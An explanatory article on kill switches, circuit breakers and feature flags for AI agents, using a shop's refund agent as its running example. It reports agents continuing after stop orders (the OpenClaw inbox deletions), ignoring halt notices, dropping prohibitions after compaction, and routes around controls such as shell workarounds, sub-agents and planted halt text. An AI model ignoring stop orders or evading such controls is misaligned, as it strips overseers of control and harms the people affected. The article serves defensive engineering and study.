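# Kill switches, circuit breakers and feature flags for AI agents

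## What it means to switch an AI agent off

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions in other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records, write software and move money, and they need a way to stop an agent that starts acting wrongly. Engineers mostly use three controls that predate AI agents: the kill switch, the circuit breaker and the feature flag.

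Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The shop is the agent's operator, meaning the organisation that runs it in its own business. The agent has three tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund and send an email.

### How the agent acts

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, describes agents as language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It names customer support as one of the two most promising uses.

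A customer writes to the shop that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The orchestrator, which is the program that runs the loop and keeps track of the task, sends the message to the model along with the shop's returns policy and a list of the tools. The model responds with a call to the order lookup tool. A tool call is a short structured request to run one outside function. The orchestrator runs the lookup and sends the result back. The model then outputs a call to refund $40, which the orchestrator passes to the payment service, and then a call to email a confirmation. The task ends when the model's next reply contains no tool call.

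The lookup changes nothing, but the refund and the email are side effects, meaning changes that a tool call makes outside the agent. The model only produces text, and money moves because the orchestrator acts on that text. Switching the agent off therefore means preventing further side effects. The shop can do this without touching the model, which may well run on another company's computers and serve thousands of other businesses. Halting the model may not be enough, because a refund already with the payment service will go through even if the model has stopped.

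Schluntz and Zhang distinguish agents from workflows, in which developers fix the order of the steps in code. In an agent, the model picks each step based on the last result, so nobody can predict how many steps a task will take. Developers therefore often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of turns. That limit will end a conversation that keeps repeating itself, but it won't prevent a wrong refund, which needs only three or four turns.

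A gateway is a separate service that the agent's model calls or tool calls must pass through, and it can refuse them. An access token is a string of characters that the orchestrator attaches to each request to prove that it may use a service. The payment service checks the token before it pays. The shop can therefore shut down the orchestrator, block refunds at the gateway or cancel the token, and some of these take effect faster than others.

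### Four controls on one faulty agent

Suppose someone at the shop deletes the line in the returns policy that limits refunds to returned goods. The agent starts refunding customers who keep their purchases. Nothing crashes, and every conversation looks polite and successful. Because the agent handles many conversations at once, it is soon issuing 30 wrong refunds a minute.

A **kill switch** is a control that stops an agent, or one of its capabilities, when a person or a rule triggers it. At the shop, a duty manager presses a button on a dashboard and the agent stops work in every conversation. Stephen Bigelow of the trade publication TechTarget describes a similar case, in which a support agent issues refunds outside the refund policy. The switch might disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and halt its current sessions. Bigelow places the switch outside the model's reasoning loop,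 where the agent cannot override it. By that standard, a new line in the model's instructions telling it to stop giving refunds is not a kill switch, because the agent can fail to follow it.

A **circuit breaker** is an automatic control that blocks further actions once a measured quantity passes a limit. The shop might set one to block the refund tool after 50 refunds in five minutes. It works with nobody watching, but it responds only to the quantity it measures. If the agent issued wrong refunds at the usual pace, this breaker would never trip.

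A **feature flag** is a stored setting, read while the software runs, that turns a capability on or off without a new release. For example, the gateway could check a setting called "refunds enabled" before each refund. If an engineer changes it from true to false, the agent can still look up orders and send email but can no longer issue refunds. *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends flags at the gateway because taking a whole agent offline over one bad feature is disproportionate. It also recommends a fallback for each capability, which defines what happens when the flag is off. Without one, the agent may fail when its refund tool stops responding. The shop's fallback could be to log the request for a member of staff and tell the customer so.

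A **rollback** returns a system to an earlier state. Operators use it in the same emergencies as the other controls, but it is a repair and stops nothing by itself. The shop can restore the old policy text quickly, although conversations that began under the faulty text may continue to use it. Recovering money from customers is slower and may be impossible, and nobody can unsend an email. Tasks that the stop interrupted raise separate difficulties.

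In practice the first three terms overlap, because "kill switch" describes what a control is for, "circuit breaker" describes what triggers it and "feature flag" describes how it is built. One piece of software in the shop could fit all three descriptions if it counted refunds, set the refund flag to false at the fiftieth, and gave the manager a button to do the same by hand. Writers also define the terms differently. Bigelow, for example, counts circuit breakers as a type of kill switch.

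### Where the controls came from

The kill switch comes from factory machinery. EU law requires an emergency stop on most machines, and the regulation that replaces the current directive in January 2027 keeps that rule. The European Commission's guidance paper *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) deals mainly with the red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The device has to stop the hazardous functions "as quickly as possible, without creating any further risks". Avoiding further risks is the harder part for agents, since an abrupt halt can leave a customer with a cancelled order and no refund.

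Two of the paper's rulings apply well to AI agents. Light curtains and pressure mats, which interrupt a machine automatically, do not count as emergency stops, and a machine that has them still needs a stop button. Likewise, a refund tool with an automatic breaker still needs a manual switch. The paper also rejects the "flap stop", a hinged flap with a red button on it that presses the ordinary stop button underneath, because the red button may not be there to press if someone leaves the flap open.

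Software engineers took the circuit breaker from electrical wiring. Michael Nygard, a software developer, described the pattern in his 2008 slides *Failure Comes in Flavors Part II*. Programs often retry a call to a remote service as soon as it fails. But a service that has just failed will probably stay broken for minutes or hours, so the retries fail too and add load to a system already under strain. Nygard's breaker wraps the risky call and counts failures. After too many, it blocks further calls, then lets one through as a test after a cooling-off period. Martin Fowler, in *Circuit Breaker* (2014), credits Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea and gives sample code in which five timeouts in a row trip the breaker and any success resets the count to zero.

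That sample code would do nothing for the shop. The payment service reports each wrong refund as a success, so the failure count would stay at zero while the money went out. The original breaker protects a program from a broken service. The shop needs protection from its own program, which is using a healthy service wrongly, and its breaker has to count refunds or dollars instead of errors. (The name has a further use: Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, apply it to an unrelated training method that interrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output.)

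Feature flags began as a way to hide unfinished work. Engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr kept all their code in a single shared version and released it several times a day, so half-built features went out to the live site. *Flipping Out*, Flickr's early account of the practice, describes how they wrapped each such feature in a setting that was false on the public servers and true on the developers' own. They could then launch the feature by changing one word. They also had "flippers", which did the same for individual users. Fowler described the technique in *Feature Flag* (2010) and warned that someone might forget to wrap one of the places where the feature appears. An agent's operator runs the same risk if the agent can reach the payment service by two routes and the flag guards only one.

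The use of feature flags in emergencies came with experience. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) sorts flags by how long they last and how often their value changes, and includes a category for flags used by operations staff. Most of these are temporary, but some systems keep a few "Kill Switches" for years to turn off non-vital features under heavy load. One online retailer that Hodgson advised used them to turn off many non-critical parts of its purchasing pages just before a high-demand product launch. Hodgson likens such a flag to a circuit breaker that a person operates by hand, and insists that staff must be able to flip it without a new release.

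### Time to stop

Time to stop is the time from the first harmful action to the last. It has four stages:

- *Noticing* lasts from the first wrong refund until a person or an alarm registers that something is wrong.
- *Deciding* lasts until someone with the authority to stop the agent does so.
- *Propagating* lasts until the stop has taken effect everywhere that the agent can act.
- *Settling* lasts until the actions already under way have finished.

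The harm is roughly the rate of harmful actions times the cost of each times the total time. At 30 wrong refunds a minute and $40 each, the shop loses $1,200 a minute. The durations below are invented for the example, and the two cases differ only in propagation.

| Stage | What happens at the shop | Stop takes effect quickly | Old tokens stay valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A finance clerk sees the refund total climbing | 20 min | 20 min |
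| Deciding | The duty manager confirms the fault and presses the button | 15 min | 15 min |
| Propagating | The payment service stops accepting the agent's requests | 1 min | 60 min |
| Settling | Refunds already in the queue go through | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total time | | 38 min | 97 min |
| Wrong refunds | | 1,140 | 2,910 |
| Loss | | $45,600 | $116,400 |

In the quick case, the manager presses the button after 35 minutes, when $42,000 has gone. Bigelow asks that a kill switch take effect within fractions of a second. That is sound advice for a fault that someone is watching as it happens, but here noticing is the slow stage, so an instant switch would save only one minute, or $1,200. Halving the time to notice would save $12,000. The breaker described earlier would save far more, because it shortens noticing and removes the need for a decision. If legitimate refunds are left out of the count,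 it trips at the fiftieth wrong refund, less than two minutes in. Another 90 go out during the three minutes of propagating and settling, bringing the loss to $5,600.

Automatic stops can trip when nothing is wrong, which is why the deciding stage exists. If a batch of kettles arrives broken, for example, a breaker can trip on the surge of legitimate refund requests and block customers who are owed their money. The manager spends part of the 15 minutes ruling out this kind of surge. A shop can shorten that time by agreeing beforehand who may press the button and on what evidence.

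The other case looks the same to the manager: the button works, and the dashboard may well show the agent as stopped. In this case, though, the stop only blocks new access tokens, and the payment service still accepts each old token until it expires, up to an hour later. Then 62 of the 97 minutes, and $74,400 of the loss, come after the button press. Noticing the problem sooner still saves $1,200 a minute, but it doesn't shorten the delay after the press. To do that, the shop has to change where it enforces the stop. An operator therefore needs to know how long each stage takes in its own systems before paying to shorten any of them.

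The multiplication gives only a rough estimate. The rate may rise as customers learn that they can get refunds without returning their purchases, and it falls during settling, so using the full rate overstates the harm in those last two minutes. Time hardly matters for some harms. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the first message does all the damage, and only a check before sending could have prevented it. For refunds, the operator can also limit the rate. With the same delays by the clerk and manager, a cap of five refunds a minute would limit the 38-minute incident to at most 190 wrong refunds and $7,600.

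## Choosing what to switch off: the agent, a tool, an intent or a customer segment

The scope of a switch is what it turns off. At the shop, the duty manager's button stops the whole agent, and turning off the "refunds enabled" flag stops one tool. A switch can also stop one intent, which is a kind of customer request such as "cancel my order", or stop the agent for one customer segment, such as everyone in one country. In each case, software compares a fact about the request with a stored rule, and how the switch can fail depends on which kind of fact it checks.

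| Scope | What the software matches | What the customer sees | How the switch can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | The agent's identity | No reply, or a handover to staff | The agent has another identity, or a token that still works |
| One tool | The tool's name | An agent that declines one action | Another tool has the same effect |
| One intent | A classifier's label | A refusal or handover for one kind of request | The classifier mislabels the request |
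| One segment | A customer attribute, such as country | Normal service for some customers only | The attribute is missing or out of date |

### How software reads a switch

In OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, a vendor-neutral specification, a program reads a flag by supplying a key, a default value and, optionally, a context, which is a set of facts about the request. The flag service returns a value, but if anything goes wrong, such as a network failure, the program must receive the default. If the shop's engineers set the default for "refunds enabled" to true, a network failure during the incident could turn refunds back on after the manager had turned them off. A default of false blocks legitimate refunds during an outage, but that is usually the less harmful mistake for a tool that moves money.

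A flag has no effect unless the program checks it and acts on it. LaunchDarkly's flag service, for example, returns settings to the application but does not handle the application's calls to the model. The program also has to read the flag often enough. In *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, the backend engineer Sachin Gupta says a common failure is to read flags only at the start of a session, so that a change never reaches conversations already under way. He recommends reading them again at every turn and checking permission before each tool call.

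In Amazon's AgentCore service, a gateway checks each tool request against the operator's policies, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Each policy specifies who is asking, which tool they want and which gateway it sits behind, and it can add conditions. The policies are written in a language called Cedar. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. An operator can therefore block something by adding one "forbid" policy, without finding and deleting the policies that allowed it. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* includes a policy that blocks every tool, one that blocks a single tool and one that blocks a single user.

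Gupta argues that a plain on/off setting covers too little of what can change in an agent, and proposes six types of flag:

- *Prompt variant* selects which version of its standing instructions the agent uses.
- *Tool access* determines which tools the agent may call, and for which customers.
- *Model routing* selects the model that handles a request.
- *Memory policy* governs what the agent keeps between sessions, for how long and about whom.
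- *Autonomy level* determines whether the agent recommends an action, prepares it for a person to confirm, or carries it out.
- *Kill switch* turns off the whole agent or one part of its behaviour.

Some of these are better remedies than an off switch. The shop's problem is in the text of its returns policy, so a prompt variant flag could restore the previous version and leave every tool working. That helps only after somebody has traced the problem to the text.

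### The whole agent

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers an Agent Kill Switch. In its first announcement, MuleSoft described using it to stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole tenant, meaning everything in one customer's account. These four levels differ in how much activity they stop, and none singles out a tool or an intent. Stopping one request or session would do little for the shop, because the faulty policy affects every conversation.

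MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, gives steps only for blocking a whole agent. The software takes the agent's identifier from its access token and looks for an exact match in a list of blocked agents. The operator has to install this check on every model proxy, the intermediary that passes an agent's requests to a model, because a proxy without it will keep serving the agent. The feature works only on gateways that the customer manages.

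Okta, which sells identity management, tells administrators to disable three records by hand to switch off one agent. These are the agent's own record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Someone also has to revoke the agent's existing tokens separately.

Some products offer less choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of 30 prominent agents, but found none for four others that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The index relies largely on public documents, so some of the four may have a stop control that their makers don't describe.

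### A tool or a capability

AWS recommends a gateway policy for each tool, which operators can change during an incident. It also asks them to test each capability's fallback as carefully as the main path. Semantic search might fall back to keyword search, and live data to a stored copy. An alarm should go off when agents use a fallback more often than usual, since that can reveal a failing tool that nobody has switched off. Customers also need to know what is unavailable. In a storyboard from Gupta's talk, an operator disables email during a conversation, and the agent tells the customer that it cannot send the message but can draft it for them to copy.

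AWS calls this capability toggling, but the policies match tool names. A capability is an effect, such as sending email, and a tool is only one way to produce it. Suppose the shop also gives its agent a shell, a tool that runs typed commands on a computer, for preparing sales reports. With the email tool disabled, the agent can still send email by running a mail program from the shell. Even an agent that isn't hostile might do this, because its task is to notify the customer and the shell still lets it.

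Anthropic describes the same gap for web access in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Controls on the web-fetching tool do not prevent network access if the agent may use the shell, because ordinary shell commands can reach any address. A rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, and the agent cannot use it from the next tool call on. A rule that denies particular shell commands is weaker because it matches their text. For example, a rule against `git push`, which uploads code, does not block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

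To switch off the agent's ability to send email, the shop can either block every tool that can send a message, including the email tool and the shell, or set the mail server to refuse email from the agent. With the second option, engineers don't have to think of every route.

Even a rule for a single tool can fail if it uses the wrong name. In the refund example in AWS's guide, the emergency rule names RefundTarget, but the code registers the target as RefundTool, so the two do not match under the guide's own naming convention. The rule that permits refunds has the same mismatch, so a shop that copied the example would soon notice that no refunds went through. If it corrected only the permit rule, it could be left with an emergency rule that does not block refunds.

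### An intent

An intent switch is useful when the harm comes from what the agent says, because no tool can be disabled to stop it. Gupta's storyboard is based on a support bot that told customers about a policy that did not exist. Disabling email would not have stopped the bot from repeating the claim in chat.

An intent switch depends on a classifier, a program that labels each message with the kind of request it contains. Classifiers commonly produce a score, which a rule compares with a threshold. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a walkthrough from a Japanese cloud consultancy, shows this at Amazon's gateway, where the policy allows or denies a request based on a safety check's scores from 0 to 1. An intent switch can use its classifier's score in the same way.

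Suppose the shop blocks refund requests, 10,000 of them arrive, and the classifier misses 5%. Then 500 get through. If the other 9,500 customers each try once more, with the same 5% chance, another 475 get through, for a total of 975. Customers who reword their requests to avoid the block will probably succeed more than 5% of the time.

A lower threshold for flagging refund requests catches more of them but also blocks more customers who want something else. If it cuts the miss rate to 2% of 10,000 refund requests but wrongly flags 3% of 90,000 other messages, 200 refund requests get through and 2,700 other messages are blocked by mistake. The shop would do better to keep the original threshold and also disable the refund tool. The 500 refund requests missed at that threshold would then reach an agent that can discuss refunds but cannot issue them.

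The check also has to finish before the agent acts. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs checks on incoming messages alongside the model by default, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time a check fails. A setting lets developers run the check first.

The customer's experience depends on how the agent handles requests it does not recognise. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, a "topic" handles one kind of request. Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic* explains that if an agent cannot determine the intent, it asks the customer again and, after two such prompts, hands over to a person. But a Microsoft support article notes that an agent with the "general knowledge" setting on may instead answer from what the model learned in training. If the shop removed its refund topic and left that setting on, the agent could make up a refund policy.

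### A customer segment

A program can switch off a customer segment only if it has the relevant customer attribute when the request arrives. Datadog's *Evaluation Context* explains that without a context, a program can still read simple on/off flags but cannot apply rules about customers. On a server, the program has to build that context for each request.

Suppose the shop must stop its agent for customers in Canada, but has a country on file only for customers who log in. If the rule blocks customers whose country is Canada, the agent will still answer anonymous visitors, including those in Canada, because their country is blank. A rule that allows only approved countries would turn away every anonymous visitor, wherever they are. Many online services do not record nationality at all, and Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model worldwide after an order about foreign nationals.

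The source of the attribute also matters. In AWS's examples, the rule reads a customer's tier from the login token but the shipping region from the tool call, which the model writes. If the model fills in the wrong region, the rule gives the wrong result. Gupta also warns that a segment recorded at the first turn of a conversation may be out of date by the twentieth.

### Sub-agents

An agent can start other agents to handle parts of a task. The shop's main agent might hand a complaint to a sub-agent that examines photographs of the damage and issues the refund. Gupta says the biggest failure he sees is sub-agents bypassing the controls. The sub-agent calls models and tools directly, so it never receives the stop signal, even though the main agent follows its flags.

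Delegating work to a sub-agent can defeat a switch at any scope. A rule that blocks the parent's identifier will not match a child with a different one. An intent check may cover the customer's message but miss the instructions the parent writes for the child. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that input checks attached to an agent run only for the first agent in a chain. In the same toolkit, output checks run only for the last. In Claude Code, by contrast, built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, according to Anthropic.

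Sub-agents need to inherit the parent's flags and any customer attributes those flags depend on. The simplest way to ensure this is to send every agent's calls through the same check.

### Broad first, then narrow

A narrow switch keeps the rest of the service running, but the operator has to diagnose the fault correctly first. If the cause is still unknown, a broader switch can stop the problem. AWS describes taking a whole agent offline over one bad feature as disproportionate, which assumes that the operator has already identified the feature.

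Suppose the shop's manager first hears of the problem from customers puzzled by refund emails. The manager concludes that the email tool is faulty and disables it. The emails stop, and so do the complaints that might have revealed the mistake, but the refunds continue at $1,200 a minute.

"Broad first, then narrow" prevents the agent from doing further damage while people investigate, but it also stops all the agent's useful work, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Let *q* be the probability that the fault is real, *h* the harm it does per minute and *s* the cost per minute of having the agent off. Leaving the agent on during the investigation costs *q* × *h* per minute on average, so stopping it is worthwhile if *q* × *h* is greater than *s*. If *h* is $1,200 and *s* is $300, stopping the agent is worthwhile when the fault is more than 25% likely to be real. Irreversible harm, such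 as a leaked address, raises *h*. An agent that people rely on for urgent help has a high *s*, so its operator needs stronger evidence before stopping it.

MuleSoft, which sells the switch, argues in its launch post that acting early on a suspicion is rational when the stop is reversible, because a false alarm causes only a few seconds of downtime. That estimate leaves out the time people need to establish that the alarm was false. If that takes 15 minutes, the shop loses $4,500, and restarting the agent does not bring back customers who gave up. The shop could reduce the loss by leaving the agent able to read records but not change them.

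Gupta recommends building the switches in a similar order, with one for the whole agent and one for each tool before any finer controls. Once the manager has found the cause, an engineer should add the gateway rule that forbids refunds before removing the one that forbids everything. In the reverse order, wrong refunds would resume between the two changes.

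## Asking a running agent to stop

An engineer needs a few minutes to write a gateway rule, but anyone can tell an agent to stop. The shop's duty manager could add "issue no more refunds" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the orchestrator sends with every call to the model. The manager could also type the order into a chat with the agent, or have the payment service return it as a notice in a tool result. These are the weakest places to put a stop, because the order is only text and works only if the model takes the text into account and acts on it.

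A request to stop can fail because it never reaches the model, or because the model gives more weight to finishing the task. An agent can also follow an instruction for hours and then lose it from memory. In a widely reported accident in February 2026, an agent appears to have lost its first instruction and then continued despite three orders to stop.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct by chat message. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, tried it for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested emails to archive or delete and waited for approval. She then used it on her real inbox with the same instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to".

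The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot of the chat, republished by Simon Willison (2026), shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it went on until she "killed all the processes on the host". It had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

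Yue's post about the accident had close to 10 million views by early March (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task nearly fills the window, the orchestrator has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she concluded that the summary had left out the instruction to wait. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

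Compaction may well explain why the deletions began, but it doesn't explain well why they continued, since Yue sent three new orders during them. The agent later apologised and wrote the approval rule into its memory as a hard rule, but that rule is still only text for the model to read.

### Messages that the model does not see

A chat message does not interrupt a tool that is already running. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that by default, a message sent during a run reaches the model the next time the orchestrator calls it. Two other modes hold messages until the run has finished, and a fourth aborts the run when a new message arrives. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes a similar choice for a coding agent, where a message can either join the current turn or wait for it to end. If one command deletes a thousand emails in a loop,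 it may finish before the model reads the order to stop. The screenshot does not show which mode Yue's agent was using. Her messages may have sat in a queue, or the model may have read them and continued anyway.

OpenClaw's developers responded within days of the accident by expanding the list of phrases that the software's own code treats as an order to abort, without involving the model (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list includes all three of Yue's phrases. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop openclaw" aborts the run but "stop deleting my email" goes to the model. The documentation tells users to ask the agent to end any processes it has left running in the background, which again relies on the model.

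Text can also reach the model and go unnoticed. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the Recuse Signal, a standard notice that servers use to ask AI agents to leave or stop work. The notice doesn't block anything. In one experiment, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini logged in to a server to check and summarize its disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, the test software inserted a notice telling automated agents to halt.

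In 20 runs, the halt notice appeared at the end of the command's output, and no agent mentioned it in its final message. In another 20, the same words arrived as a message in the conversation, and every agent mentioned them. An agent reading command output for a disk figure apparently ignores the rest. Some agents could have noticed the halt without reporting it, but that would hardly explain the difference between 0 of 20 runs and all 20.

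### Requests that the task outweighs

None of those 40 runs stopped. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the check. In 20 runs the agent acknowledged the notice, but only after finishing. The agents did nothing to disable the halt, so this was not deliberate resistance to shutdown. Munirathinam allows that some may have been wrapping up. The remaining commands only read data, but at the shop the remaining steps could be refunds.

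Munirathinam repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, putting the notice in the command output. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs and acknowledged the notice in 19. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none.

Agents are more likely to refuse a task than to abandon one. In a separate experiment, the notice appeared at login and told agents they were not allowed on the server. Four models together withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55% of its trials, GPT-4o in 75%, and GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100%. A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, registered the notice in only three of its 20 trials and went ahead in all three.

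Whether a model withdraws at login is a poor predictor of whether it will stop mid-task. GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at login but never stopped once it had started, while Gemini was the least likely of the four models to withdraw at login but usually stopped mid-task. Other instructions can also affect whether a model goes ahead. In a small earlier test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its system prompt said that the server's owner had authorised the check. Notices asking agents to slow down made no measurable difference to how many commands they ran, so operators can't count on them.

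Munirathinam's last experiment compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to, using six models on a simulated task. When the halt notice appeared in a tool result and the model decided whether to stop, 28 of 120 runs stopped. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100 runs. In a second set of runs, a program outside the model scanned each tool result for the same notice and ended the loop itself. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice and none of the 60 without one. The perfect score follows from the design, because the program has no task to weigh against the halt, but the test does provide evidence that the program handled six real models' tool calls.

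These models are older than today's, and newer ones may comply more often. However, the one later model in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, was among the five that each stopped in no more than 5 of 20 runs when asked. The tasks were also short, and an agent hours into a job might respond differently. An operator that wants to rely on requests should measure how often its own model stops when asked during its own tasks.

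Agents also seem to struggle with other instructions that arrive mid-task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew the request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that the new message had made obsolete. An agent that misses a withdrawn request could easily miss an order to stop everything, though the two are not quite the same.

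### Instructions lost from memory

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recreated the inbox accident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the agent tools to list, read and delete email, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any session. After compaction, the researchers sent a message that prompted it to continue but did not authorise deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

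The summary still contained the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The difference supports Yue's explanation, though it cannot confirm what happened on her machine. Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam email. After such a change, restoring the instruction still leaves the agent with a task description that contradicts it.

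Where an instruction is placed affects whether it survives compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break the rules. No model did so while the rule was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of trials, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. Chen kept the summaries short, which makes losing a rule more likely. In a smaller test with three models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, but had no effect when the rule was in a system prompt that the orchestrator excluded from compaction. The shop's manager should therefore put "issue no more refunds" in the system prompt rather than the chat, after checking that compaction leaves the prompt unchanged.

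More recent models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a long task with three rules against cheating. Although the orchestrator explicitly requested that summaries include constraints, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two. The losses accumulated because each summary draws on the one before and nothing restores a lost rule. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

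Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose during compaction. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of users' statements about what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, which doesn't include the prohibitions. A stop order is also a prohibition, so if the manager bans refunds in the chat, the agent may comply until its next compaction and then start issuing them again.

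Developers can store such rules separately and reinsert them after every compaction. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions this way, and violations fell to zero in Chen's main tests. This helps the agent retain the rules, but the 13 sessions with deletions show that a model can still disregard a rule it has just received.

### Stopping someone else's agent

A website that finds another party's agent misusing it can try to stop the agent by putting text in its own pages, since it has no access to the agent's orchestrator. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a benchmark called KillBench to measure how well this works. They gave web agents harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data. The second page each agent visited contained text meant to stop it. They compared four kinds of text, including a direct command, a legal warning and one that an automated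 search had selected for its effect.

The searched text worked best. On average, 47% of the agents that read it halted immediately, before doing anything harmful. The rate was 46% for the direct command, 23% for the legal warning and 4% for the least effective text. Averaged over all four texts, it was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Google's Gemma4. The rate fell sharply when the agent's system prompt included an instruction to ignore such text. These figures are upper limits for real websites, because the benchmark ensured that the agent read the text, whereas on a real site it might never open the right page.

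The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks when the page had no halting text, 22% when it had the searched text, and less than 1% when it had the direct command. A site that used either text would stop most of the legitimate agents that visit it.

Another reason not to rely on halt notices in web pages or tool results is that developers want models to distrust instructions found there. An agent that follows such instructions will also follow ones planted by an attacker (prompt injection). As models get better at resisting this attack, halt notices will become less effective.

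### What a request is still good for

Asking an agent to stop takes little effort, and an agent that complies can finish tidily. Under the Recuse specification, an agent that receives a halt notice may complete only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state. It should then report what it has done and why it stopped, which it could not do if someone had killed its process. Each notice has an identifier, so the operator can record which agents it asked to stop and when.

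If the harm is still going on, operators should enforce the stop before sending the agent a request. At the shop, the manager would first block refunds at the gateway and then ask the agent to tell waiting customers that a member of staff will take over. If the agent ignores the message, some customers wait without an explanation, but no more refunds go out. If the manager asks first, each minute spent waiting to see whether the agent complies costs $1,200. Either way, the manager should check the agent's report against the payment service's records, because the model writes that report and may get it wrong.

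## Enforcing a stop from outside the agent

An outside stop takes away something the agent needs to act, so it does not depend on how the model responds. To issue a refund, the shop's agent needs a running orchestrator, a reply from the model, a path to the payment service, a token the service accepts, and a machine with a network connection. The shop can take away any of these, but each way of doing so has its own gaps and delays.

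### A flag in the orchestrator

The control closest to the agent is a flag that the orchestrator reads before each step. When the flag is off, the orchestrator makes no more model calls or tool calls. A duty manager can change it from a dashboard, and the change takes effect at the next check, usually within seconds. It does not interrupt a step that has already begun, so if the agent has just started a ten-minute bulk refund, the refunds continue until it finishes. The flag also has no effect on programs that never read it, such as an agent that an employee installed without telling anyone.

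The operator must be able to change the flag while the agent runs, but the agent must not be able to change it. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends keeping the flag outside the agent's process, in a shared database, a flag service or an environment variable. An environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts, is a poor choice because the running program keeps its own copy. If an engineer changes the variable elsewhere, the change won't reach the agent until someone restarts it, while code running inside the agent can change the copy at any time. The post's sample code uses an environment variable for the demonstration and suggests a database or flag service for real use.

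### A gateway for model calls

An agent cannot choose its next step without a model, so blocking its access to models can stop it. On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch" that does this through a gateway, either its own or another company's (EconoTimes, *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development*, 2026). The software can detect what agents are doing, but a person has to decide to cut one off and later to reinstate it (Subin, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, 2026).

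CrowdStrike's press release, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), describes a broader control that lets a defender terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its network access. But EconoTimes reports that CrowdStrike is still developing the controls for endpoints (the laptops and servers where agents run), cloud services, identities and business applications, and has set no date for terminating agents on endpoints. CrowdStrike's own summary of the launch (2026) fits this narrower account, mentioning control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. Buyers should treat the November release as a model gateway switch.

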